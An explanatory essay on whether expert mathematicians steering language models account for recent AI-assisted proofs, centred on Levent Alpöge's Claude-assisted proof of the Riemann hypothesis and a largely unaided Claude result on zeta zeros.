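# Do expert mathematicians directing a language model outperform the model working alone on research problems?

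## What does it mean to direct a model, and what does it mean for it to work alone?

Mathematicians now use large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to try to prove statements that nobody has proved before. In 2026 they settled several famous problems this way. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as code that a computer can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists these results and about a dozen more.

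People played very different parts in such results. In *expert direction*, a trained mathematician makes choices for the model during its work, such as which approach to try, which intermediate result to aim for or which attempt to give up. In an *unaided run*, the model gets the statement of the problem and no further mathematical input from a person. The *steering argument* is the claim that, where an expert took part, the expert's choices largely explain the result. A version of it appears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, which noted in April 2026 that a sceptic could still attribute every joint discovery to humans using AI as a tool.

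### Models, agents, scaffolds and Lean

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one), adds a token to the text, and repeats. It can use only its training and the text so far, which is called the context.

Liu says the most popular definition of an agent is a model plus a harness, which many people call a *scaffold*. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model. If the model writes a request for a literature search, the scaffold runs the search and pastes the results into the context. It can also run many copies of the model, store notes, or pass a finished proof to a fresh copy for criticism. Chat products already include some of these functions. When Liu reports what a model did "alone", Liu means the model used through its web interface at the strongest setting, and such interfaces come with web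 search and code execution.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a small trusted program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows. Acceptance shows that the proof establishes the statement as coded. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that acceptance does not show whether mathematicians meant that statement or whether the result is new. It also does not show who chose the approach to the proof.

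Unlike an exam question, which has an answer the examiner knows, a research problem may be unsolvable with existing methods. Liu adds that a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. Research proofs are also longer, and one wrong lemma (an intermediate result that a larger proof relies on) can waste all the work that depends on it. Expert direction could help here, since a person who spots a bad approach early could save days of work.

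Some tests fall between directing a model and letting it work alone. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one in about five pages or less but had not published the answers.

### The stages of a research result

Liu divides research into six stages, and *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides it into four. Both treat the search for a proof as a single stage, but most expert direction happens within that stage, so it helps to divide it further. In an invented example, far easier than real research, a mathematician named Ruth notices that 9 and 14 are sums of consecutive positive integers (9 = 4 + 5 and 14 = 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), but she can't find such a sum for 8.

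**Choosing the problem.** Ruth decides to ask which numbers are sums of consecutive integers. Usually a person makes this choice, though software can. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that can survey catalogues of open problems, pick one and write its own task.

**Stating the problem precisely.** Ruth's question has a trivial answer as it stands. Every number qualifies if a single number counts as a sum, or if negative numbers are allowed, since 8, for example, is the sum of the integers from −7 to 8. She has to ask for two or more *positive* integers. Models sometimes answer a version of a problem that wasn't intended. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the technically correct answers Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia gave to open Erdős problems addressed a reading Erdős had not intended. The scaffold in *ProofCouncil*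 (2026) includes a step in which a model checks the problem's wording and writes a cleaned version.

**Choosing a route.** Ruth could try induction, proving the claim for each number from the one before it, or she could look at odd divisors. She can choose a route herself or leave the model to explore. The scaffold in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) develops several routes in parallel and advances one only when its open claims are precise enough to assign as separate tasks. Sometimes the model supplies the route and people follow it. Feng and colleagues report that, for a paper on independence polynomials, Aletheia produced an outline with the crucial ideas and two mathematicians worked out the details.

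**Splitting it into lemmas.** The odd-divisor route needs two lemmas. The first is that every number with an odd divisor greater than 1 is a sum of the required kind, and the second is that no power of 2 is. Every positive integer either has such a divisor or is a power of 2, so together the lemmas answer the question.

**Proving them.** For the first lemma, let *d* be an odd divisor of *n* greater than 1, and take the *d* consecutive integers centred on *n*/*d*. Their average is *n*/*d*, so they add up to *n*. With *n* = 9 and *d* = 3, this gives 2 + 3 + 4. For the second, *k* consecutive integers starting at *a* add up to *k*(2*a* + *k* − 1)/2. One of the factors *k* and 2*a* + *k* − 1 is always odd, and both exceed 1, so the total has an odd divisor greater than 1, which no power of 2 has.

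**Dropping dead ends.** Induction cannot work here, because 7 = 3 + 4 but 8 has no such sum. Ruth might see this at once and tell the model to stop trying it. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent left to itself may pursue an unproductive direction for too long. Scaffolds also try to deal with this. Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, has an instruction to work out what several failed plans have in common before the next round begins.

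**Checking.** The proof of the first lemma has a gap. For *n* = 14 and *d* = 7 it produces −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which are not all positive. The repair is easy, since −1 cancels 1 and the zero drops out, leaving 2 + 3 + 4 + 5. The same cancelling works in general and always leaves at least two numbers. Ruth, a second copy of the model, or Lean could catch the gap. This kind of gap is typical. In the second round of First Proof, referees repeatedly found AI solutions that were meticulous on routine parts but glossed over the hardest steps (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

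**Judging novelty.** Ruth's theorem is old, and textbooks set it as an exercise. An expert might know that, and the model might find it out by searching the literature.

People wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers, on the principle that only a person can take responsibility for a paper's contents. In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, as Liu recounts.

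Expert direction covers the middle items on this list, which are the route, the lemmas and the dead ends. Checking also becomes direction once the checker's objection goes back to the model. Someone, or some software, has to choose and state the problem before the run, so even an unaided run depends on how well that was done.

The amount a person types is a poor guide to how much they contributed. Ruth might type only "look at odd divisors", but those four words reveal most of the proof. Tian and Narayanan advise against dividing credit by percentage because time spent, amount of text and originality all give different figures, and because one party's reduction may make the other's lemma possible.

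### Degrees of working alone

"The model did it alone" can describe quite different arrangements. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treats the level of human supervision as one of several details that any claim about AI capability must specify. He complains that reports often omit the number of attempts, the human scaffolding and the computing power used.

In the simplest arrangement, a person gives the model the problem in a single prompt and waits. In the second round of First Proof, the organisers ran every system themselves, allowed no interaction after the start and set a limit of 24 hours. Abouzaid and colleagues rate the systems' autonomy in that round as "near-guaranteed". They list it as "not verified" for the first round, in which participants ran their own systems.

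The next category is *neutral encouragement*, meaning messages such as "keep going" that carry no mathematical content. These messages still enlarge the *compute budget*, the amount of model work allowed on a problem. They can also reveal an expert's judgment. If Ruth writes "keep going" only when the answer is wrong, she is telling the model that it is wrong.

A scaffold designed by mathematicians is harder to classify. Aletheia has one component that writes a solution, one that criticises it and one that revises it, and they repeat until the critic approves or the attempts run out. Rethlas has written instructions for building toy examples, looking for counterexamples and proposing ways to split a problem. Both systems were given mathematicians' habits before the run, but these habits are general and would help no more with Ruth's problem than with anyone else's. A run inside such a scaffold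 still counts as unaided as long as the instructions contain nothing about the specific problem, such as a line about odd divisors.

The scaffold can matter a good deal. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Deep Think, another Google system on the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of them with about twice the computing power. The test favours Aletheia, since it leaves out any problem that only Deep Think could solve, but it still shows that results for "the model alone" depend on which scaffold is used.

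Some experts step in only at the end. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on proofs in Banach space theory, combined the model's search with human problem selection, verification, repair and exposition. Repair is hard to classify because it can mean correcting a sign or supplying a missing idea. A final checker may also select among attempts. If she reads ten and publishes only the one that works, she adds no ideas but makes the model look more reliable than it is.

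In the most directed case, an expert chooses the approach. Google built the workspace in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) for this, so that a user can redirect agents while they work. An expert can also give direction in advance. On the five-level scale of Zimmer and colleagues, an agent at the highest level works for hours or days without waiting for input between experiments, and their longest session ran for over 20 hours. But the researcher first gives the agent a research plan, which may list failed approaches and promising directions. Hours without human contact are therefore weak evidence that the model worked alone, and the contents of the prompt matter more.

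One project can also mix these arrangements. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a study of the mathematics behind language models, the agent worked from the first prompt to a finished answer with no human input. The researchers then decided to look for an explicit counterexample, which the autonomous runs had not produced, but left the proofs to the agent. The agent found a large counterexample after a one-line request and a small one after further requests.

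### The Aletheia taxonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a standard way of labelling such results, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Each result gets a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance, which is judged regardless of the method. H means that people produced the core mathematics, C that people and the AI each contributed something essential, and A that the AI produced the core "without any essential human intervention". They classify their own results as follows.

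| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Several Erdős problems |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable | Arithmetic volumes; robust Markov decision processes | Independence polynomials; generalised problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance (top five journals) | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

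The two bottom rows were empty in February 2026 but would not be now. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture worthy of a top journal.

Separating the axes is useful because an easy result found with no help and a deep one found with a lot of it are different achievements. But the autonomy axis depends on the word "essential", which the paper never defines, so it is unclear whether a hint like "look at odd divisors" counts as an essential intervention. The paper does have a rule for the reverse case. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea, but the AI makes no real mathematical contribution of its own, the result is level H, even if the research would not have happened otherwise. The paper has no matching rule for a human remark that leads the model to the right approach.

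Feng and colleagues' own classifications show that their labels are hard to apply. They place the paper on Markov decision processes at level H, partly because its human authors "could have supplied" Aletheia's contributions themselves, yet Aletheia's bound was better than any the mathematicians had found. The eigenweights paper is level A "aside from posing the original questions", so humans can choose the problem without changing the label. The labels also don't record the scaffold, the compute budget or the failed attempts. Level 2 deliberately covers everything from minor papers to extremely influential ones, and Feng and colleagues leave the final standards to mathematicians. They suggest publishing the labels with a card that lists who asked for what and what the model returned.

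The card is more useful than the letter for judging the steering argument. Jiang and colleagues likewise want a history of interventions that records who selected the problem, who chose among branches and who corrected errors. Ruth's four words are on record, so readers can decide how essential those words were.

### Three comparisons

Even with a complete record, one can choose the wrong baseline. Comparing an expert-model pair with the model alone shows what the expert adds, while comparing the pair with the expert alone shows what the model adds. A third option is to compare the model with the expert. A mathematician who says that a model saved her a year of work has made the second comparison, which doesn't show whether the model could have done the work without her.

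People working with an AI can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The people scored 55% and the AI 73%. Together they scored 69%, which was 14 points above the people alone and 4 below the AI alone. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, the people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, better than either alone.

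Vaccaro and colleagues use *augmentation* for a human–AI pair that outperforms the human alone, and *synergy* for a pair that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Across 106 experiments, they found augmentation on average but no synergy. Most of the experiments used short tasks very unlike research mathematics, and few gave people a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found tentative signs of higher synergy where participants learned the right answers during the experiment.

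In mathematics, the relevant measure is the expert's *uplift*, which is the change in *success rate* when an expert joins and everything else stays fixed. The success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. We can't measure uplift from a single solved problem, however famous. We also can't measure it from the collaborations that Jiang and colleagues reviewed up to October 2026, because they used different tools and tasks and don't form a controlled comparison.

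## Did the mathematician or the model prove the Riemann hypothesis?

Much of the debate about steering concerns one result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026. Alpöge has described what he and Claude each did, so the case shows what must be true for the steering argument to hold and how much of that the known facts support.

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … extended to complex values of *s*. Equivalently, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*.

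Alpöge released a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two expert bodies confirmed the next day that the code proves the classical hypothesis. These were the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, the groups behind Lean and its main library of formalised mathematics. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a wider family of functions. The theorem is therefore established, and the remaining dispute is over whether the mathematician or the model accounts for the result.

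### The steering argument in four premises

Commentators usually put the steering argument in a sentence or two. Written out for a particular result, it needs four premises:

1. A trained mathematician made mathematical choices during the model's work.
2. The result depended on those choices, so the same model would have failed with poor ones.
3. The model would not have made equally good choices by itself with the same compute budget.
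4. No other difference, such as a better model, more computing power or more attempts, explains the success equally well.

If all four hold, the expert's direction largely explains the result.

A good account of the work can support premises 1 and 2, but those two premises don't prove much. When Ruth tells a model to look at odd divisors, she makes a mathematical choice that the proof depends on, but a decent model might have thought of odd divisors within a minute anyway. Premise 3 excludes that possibility, and only unaided runs can really test it. To assess premise 4, we have to look at what else was unusual about the project, and Alpöge's project was unusual in many other ways.

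### What Alpöge says he and Claude each did

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's statement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself working on a combination of "two quite different ideas present in a toy setting", a simpler problem that resembles the real one. He calls one of the ideas "already new and shocking" because it made a famous relative of the Riemann hypothesis very simple. He says he then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and from there Claude began to leave him in awe.

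The famous relative is almost certainly the Riemann hypothesis over function fields, since Alpöge later discusses Stepanov's proof of it. In that version, polynomials with coefficients in a finite number system, such as the remainders modulo a prime *p*, take the place of whole numbers. The hypothesis then implies that the number of solutions modulo *p* to an equation like *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 differs from *p* by at most a fixed multiple of √*p*. André Weil proved this in the 1940s, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary method.

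Stepanov's method uses repeated roots. For *p* = 10,007, about half of the possible values of *x*, or roughly 5,000, should give a solution. Suppose we can build a nonzero polynomial of degree 510,000 that has a root repeated at least 100 times at each of those values. Counting repeats, a polynomial has at most as many roots as its degree, so there can be at most 510,000/100 = 5,100 such values, which is close to the true number. If each root counted only once, the limit would be 510,000, which is useless because *x* has only 10,007 possible values.

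A root of a polynomial repeats if the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which is why, Alpöge explains, multiplicity (the number of times a root repeats) is hard to find over the integers.

His proof with Claude uses a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into an automorphic form for a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain imitates multiplicity. Alpöge writes that the ideas from the toy setting "led us" to try chaining the lifts, without crediting that step to either of them. He writes that Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a von Mangoldt sum, which is a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *X*. If *X* is a million, that makes a thousand lifts. Alpöge predicts that this will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and writes that there were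 tens of such moments.

The number √*X* is less mysterious to someone who knows Stepanov's method, where the multiplicity is also around the square root of the size of the number system. That is why the example used 100 for *p* = 10,007. Alpöge adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" So the contribution by Claude that he chose to highlight follows an analogy he had already set up. It still isn't trivial, because a chain that long is a strange object and someone had to make the proof work.

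Alpöge writes in the statement that the two ideas were "present" in the toy setting and that he had the pair combining them. He doesn't quite claim to have invented the ideas there. His timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a result called the Stepanov determinant, and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The "new and shocking" idea may therefore have come from OpenAI's result. If it did, Alpöge contributed by seeing what the idea was good for and where to take it. That is still expert direction, and possibly the most valuable kind, but some of the route may have come from a different company's model.

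### Could Claude have done it without him?

Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone. He was responding to the many people on social media who seemed to think it had. Marcus wrote that Alpöge gave the AI extensive guidance over a period of months, and didn't just type "Solve Riemann" and get the final answer. He also quoted Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

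This is good evidence that Alpöge directed the work and that his direction mattered, but much weaker evidence that Claude needed him. Marcus assumes that it did when he argues that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician to guide the whole process". We know only that a mathematician did guide it. Szegedy's remark is ambiguous too, because Alpöge's "life choices" presumably include taking a job at Anthropic, which gave him access to its models as well as a chance to use his judgment.

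The strongest evidence for Marcus's position would be a failed unaided run with the same model and compute budget. The closest recorded attempt dates from August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis on request but had found a new result about the zeta function's zeros in the process. That attempt came before OpenAI announced its determinant, and the model may have been weaker, so expert direction wasn't the only thing that changed between August and November.

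The "period of months" also looks doubtful, because Alpöge's timeline for this proof covers 41 days. He does write of working with Claude "in recent months", but he is describing the breadth of what they did together. Still, a person can give a lot of direction in 41 days, especially someone who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, as MoveTheNeedle.news notes.

Some of Marcus's other points don't fit well with the steering argument. He stresses that the solution relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that hundreds if not thousands of people built. These tools may explain why AI has got further in mathematics than in medicine, but they don't explain why Alpöge succeeded where other mathematicians with the same tools didn't. Marcus also compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he calls an amazing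 use of brute force. Deep Blue picked its own moves during the games. If the Riemann proof was brute force in the same sense, computing power deserves more of the credit and what Marcus calls Alpöge's "brilliant instincts" deserve less.

Alpöge, however, writes, "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The journalist Jesse Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, takes him to be giving Claude more of the credit. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will look back on the proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo found by itself in a 2016 match and which few human experts would have considered.

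Alpöge's remark is about the final stage of the work, though, and he says he led the way until the pair reached the right setting. He also works for the company that sells Claude. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), describes his statement as partly "a paean to Claude". Still, his testimony deserves some weight, because he saw the work first-hand and, by praising Claude, gives up some of the credit for the most famous theorem in mathematics.

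To conclude, as Yates does, that AI has overtaken people, we'd have to know how Claude does without a person, and nobody has made that comparison. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and Alpöge hadn't managed it by himself either. Mowshowitz reports that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, who made a separate attempt without a comparable AI collaboration, says his 940-page manuscript is far from ready. So Alpöge and Claude together did better than people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation.

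### Being necessary and doing most of the work

Marcus and Alpöge can both be right because they are addressing different questions. Marcus makes a claim about what would have happened without the expert, while Alpöge's remark about the finish line is about how much of the work each contributor actually did. Ruth's four words might be necessary for a proof even if the model writes every line. Conversely, someone might do most of the work on a proof that the model would have finished without them.

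Measured by volume, Claude did nearly all of the work. If the work ran from 6 October to the release on 20 November, the pair produced 17 million lines of Lean at an average of more than four lines a second, day and night. Olle Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's written explanation of the proof exceeds 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute without sleep would take nearly six months, so Alpöge can't have read it all before he went public.

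Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Both accept, or are willing to assume, that Alpöge doesn't understand all of the proof he directed. This matters for the steering argument because he can't have supplied the parts he doesn't understand.

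But volume is a crude measure, because a hundred thousand pages of routine checking may matter less than one good choice of setting. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, and soon. A fifty-page version would make it much clearer which ideas the proof needs, and it would then be worth asking who came up with them.

Calling the expert "necessary" also requires saying what the expert was necessary for. Perhaps there would have been no proof by November 2026 without Alpöge, but Claude or a later model would have found one alone by 2028. Perhaps the work needed a good number theorist, but any of several hundred could have filled that role. Marcus's claim is about "current AI", so it leaves the first possibility open. Szegedy's remark is about Alpöge in particular and would need different evidence.

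Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof and criticizes Alpöge for not disclosing how much he used. The post also lists "expert guidance" among the things AI needs to solve the remaining big problems, so it is compatible with the steering argument, although the two are often treated as rivals. If the proof would have failed without either Alpöge or Anthropic's computers, we can't tell from that which mattered more.

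Persiflage borrows an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt to describe what Alpöge did. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library holds every possible book of a certain length, and nearly all of them are gibberish. In this comparison, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. Finding the right book is the whole difficulty in such a library, so the comparison is less dismissive than it sounds. A reader objected to the wording, and Persiflage agreed that it unintentionally suggested a lack of agency, adding, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

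Alpöge's account suggests that he chose where to search and Claude found the result there. This is good support for premises 1 and 2, which say that an expert made choices and that the result depended on them. It gives little support to premise 3, because we don't know whether Claude would have searched the same area by itself.

### One mathematician behind several results

A better argument for steering comes from Alpöge's record. On 19 July 2026, he announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had used Claude Fable 5, which was also available outside Anthropic. He and another mathematician have since released results on the equations of fluid flow. Persiflage writes that Alpöge, perhaps more than any other individual, "has proven adept at sculpting AI to prove new theorems".

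The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian of a map is the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) states the conjecture as the claim that every polynomial map whose Jacobian is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. For example, the map *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a Jacobian of 1 everywhere, and its polynomial inverse sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*).

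A map with a non-zero Jacobian has an inverse near any given point, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. A counterexample to the conjecture, which had been open since 1939, is a map with a constant non-zero Jacobian that sends two different points to the same place. Such a map is hard to find, but checking one takes only routine algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

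This case favours the steering argument because other people had the model too. Any mathematician with access to Fable 5 could have asked it about the Jacobian conjecture, but Alpöge was the one who obtained a counterexample. If only the model mattered, we might expect successes to be spread among its users, and it would be surprising for the same person to be behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later.

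Even simple direction could have determined whether Fable 5 succeeded. The Jacobian conjecture is false, so a user who asked for a proof was asking for something impossible, and asking for a counterexample instead takes only one line. But an amateur could also have asked for a proof in one run and a counterexample in the next, so a choice can be decisive without requiring much expertise.

The main weakness of the pattern is that nobody knows how many attempts Alpöge or anyone else made, because people rarely announce that they tried a famous problem with a model and failed. His success with the Jacobian conjecture would be strong evidence of skill if a thousand experts had spent weeks on it with Fable 5 and got nowhere, but very weak evidence if hardly anyone else had tried.

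Suppose that every attempt at a famous problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success, whoever makes it. If a thousand mathematicians make one attempt each, and one well-equipped employee of an AI company makes a thousand, then on average the mathematicians solve one problem between them and the employee also solves one. People would naturally ask how he had solved as many problems as all the mathematicians combined, even though each of his attempts was no more likely to succeed than theirs.

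Alpöge was well equipped. Häggström writes that the Riemann proof came from "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, so people outside the company could not have tried the same thing. Even with a public model like Fable 5, an employee may be able to run more copies for longer than a subscriber can. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's record is due to skill and how much to "better models and more compute", but thinks both must have played a part. That seems right, and it leaves little support for premise 4, the claim that nothing else explains the success equally well.

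Alpöge also chose which problems to work on. This may be a large part of his skill, but it happens before the model starts, so it isn't expert direction. A mathematician who is good at spotting problems that are ready to be solved could build an impressive record while adding very little during the runs.

However, the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a convenient choice. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. Yudkowsky says one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving the famous problems that turned out to be easier for it. Alpöge may have chosen the moment well, though. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can lie.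 Human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Number theorists everywhere then had new material to work with, but very few had Anthropic's best model.

Some of the credit may belong to people who had no part in the prompting. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a note from a paper that appears to be related to the Jacobian work. In the note, one author writes that an unfinished version had been publicly available since January 2025 without his knowledge, and that he believes it later "became a feed of the AI models". The note isn't evidence that Fable 5 used the draft to find the counterexample, but if it did, neither Alpöge's direction nor the model's own ability would fully explain the result.

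The pattern also depends on which results one counts. Persiflage singles out Alpöge while "leaving aside the OpenAI dump", meaning the 722 manuscripts of 6 October. If one includes them, most of the year's AI mathematics has nothing to do with him. The pattern therefore concerns only his share of the results that had a person's name attached.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP in late November, and that OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The theorem, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, implies that no fast method of a certain algebraic kind can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. We wouldn't expect two companies to finish within hours of each other if the proof depended on one person's rare skill at directing a model. The timing would be stronger evidence if we knew who directed each proof, and how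 closely.

It would be most informative to compare Alpöge with his own colleagues. Anthropic employs other mathematicians, including Ralph Furman, who examined the August result with him and presumably has similar access to models and computing power. If colleagues like Furman spent as much time on equally difficult problems and solved far fewer, Alpöge's direction would be the most likely reason. If they solved about as many, his record would mostly be due to working at Anthropic.

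## What have models found without an expert choosing the route?

Jarred Sumner, a colleague of Alpöge's at Anthropic who isn't a mathematician, also got a new theorem about the zeta function from Claude. In the summer of 2026 he asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Sumner's messages as mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

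If that description is right, a model can find something new without an expert choosing its route. One example is enough to show this, though it would take many to estimate how often models succeed alone. The conclusion therefore depends on exactly what Claude found and what Sumner typed.

### What Claude proved in August

Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that the share of zeros on the critical line is greater than zero. Norman Levinson raised the lower bound to one third in 1974, and refinements of his method had raised it to 5/12 by 2020. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, used a different approach that goes back to a 1973 paper by Hugh Montgomery.

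Montgomery assumed the hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning that they don't repeat. In a range with 1,200 zeros, counting repeats, suppose each location scores the square of the number of zeros there. A simple zero scores 1, and a double zero scores 4, or 2 for each of the two zeros it counts as. From facts about the primes, Montgomery calculated that the total score is at most about 4/3 of the number of zeros, or 1,600 here. If 800 zeros are simple, the other 400 score at least 2 each, so the total is already at least 1,600. Fewer simple zeros would put the total over the limit, so at least 800, or two thirds, must be simple.

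Without the hypothesis this argument fails, because zeros off the line can make negative contributions to the total. Such zeros come in pairs, mirrored across the line. Claude encoded the zeros in a large symmetric matrix and counted its positive eigenvalues (eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions). Each location on the line and each pair off it accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. The primes guarantee at least 900 positive eigenvalues for 1,200 zeros. If there are *x* locations on the line and *p* pairs off it, then *x* + *p* is at least 900, while *x* + 2*p* is at most 1,200. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second shows that *x* is at least 600, which is half the number of zeros.

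Claude then replaced the eigenvalue count with a new inequality about matrices, which plays the same role as Montgomery's scores. The inequality implies that *x* is at least 4 × 1,200 − 2 × 1,200 − 1,600 = 800. This is two thirds of 1,200, the same proportion Montgomery obtained, but without assuming the hypothesis. A better choice of test functions raises the proportion to 67.2%.

Number theorists had prepared much of this. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had shown that Montgomery's calculation with primes works without assuming the hypothesis, as had Aryan, whom Anthropic credits only in a later version of its post. Goldston and Suriajaya had also asked in print what would follow if the rest of his proof could do without it. In its paper, Claude credits this group with "every analytic ingredient the argument uses". Experts had therefore published part of the route,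 but none of them was involved in the run.

### What Sumner typed

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* contains a history of the whole project, which Claude compiled from its logs. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains some of Sumner's messages and annotated transcripts of the two subagents (copies of Claude with their own instructions) that produced the decisive ideas.

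In a first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. About ten days later, Sumner started a second session and told Claude to resume and take "a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude replied that its earlier notes held no partial proof and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". When Sumner pressed it, Claude began a broad search anyway.

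From then on one copy of Claude, the coordinator, wrote instructions for subagents and read their reports. It launched 60, of which 58 ran. Two found the key ideas, 30 worked on the hypothesis without making progress, 13 checked claims, and two handled the literature and the writing. In its post, Anthropic credits the remaining 13 with contributing ideas to the successful pair. According to the fuller history, only six of them were useful to the paper, and the other seven worked on different results.

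Most of the messages Anthropic quotes from Sumner are neutral encouragement, but some have mathematical content. Early on he offered three ideas, including one based on the Deuring–Heilbronn phenomenon, in which a zero in a forbidden place pushes other zeros away. Anthropic doesn't explain where Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, got them. Claude assigned a subagent to each idea, and all three attempts failed. The subagent that later found the one-half argument did not have the reports from those attempts on its reading list.

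He also influenced how widely Claude searched. When he asked what steps would bring a proof closer, Claude described a ladder of six rungs, from a simple checking tool up to the hypothesis itself. Sumner answered, "Let's do all rungs now." One of the highest rungs, which Claude had labelled a moonshot, failed, but twelve hours later that failure gave the coordinator the idea for the successful line of work. A user who had asked only for the realistic rungs would probably have missed the theorem, but asking for all of them required no mathematical knowledge.

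That evening, when almost every report was negative, he typed "c and then let's come up with more ideas and directions". Option c was apparently an item on a list from Claude, and it led to little more than a known theorem. In response to the request for more ideas, Claude proposed seven new directions and launched four of them, including the one that produced the one-half argument.

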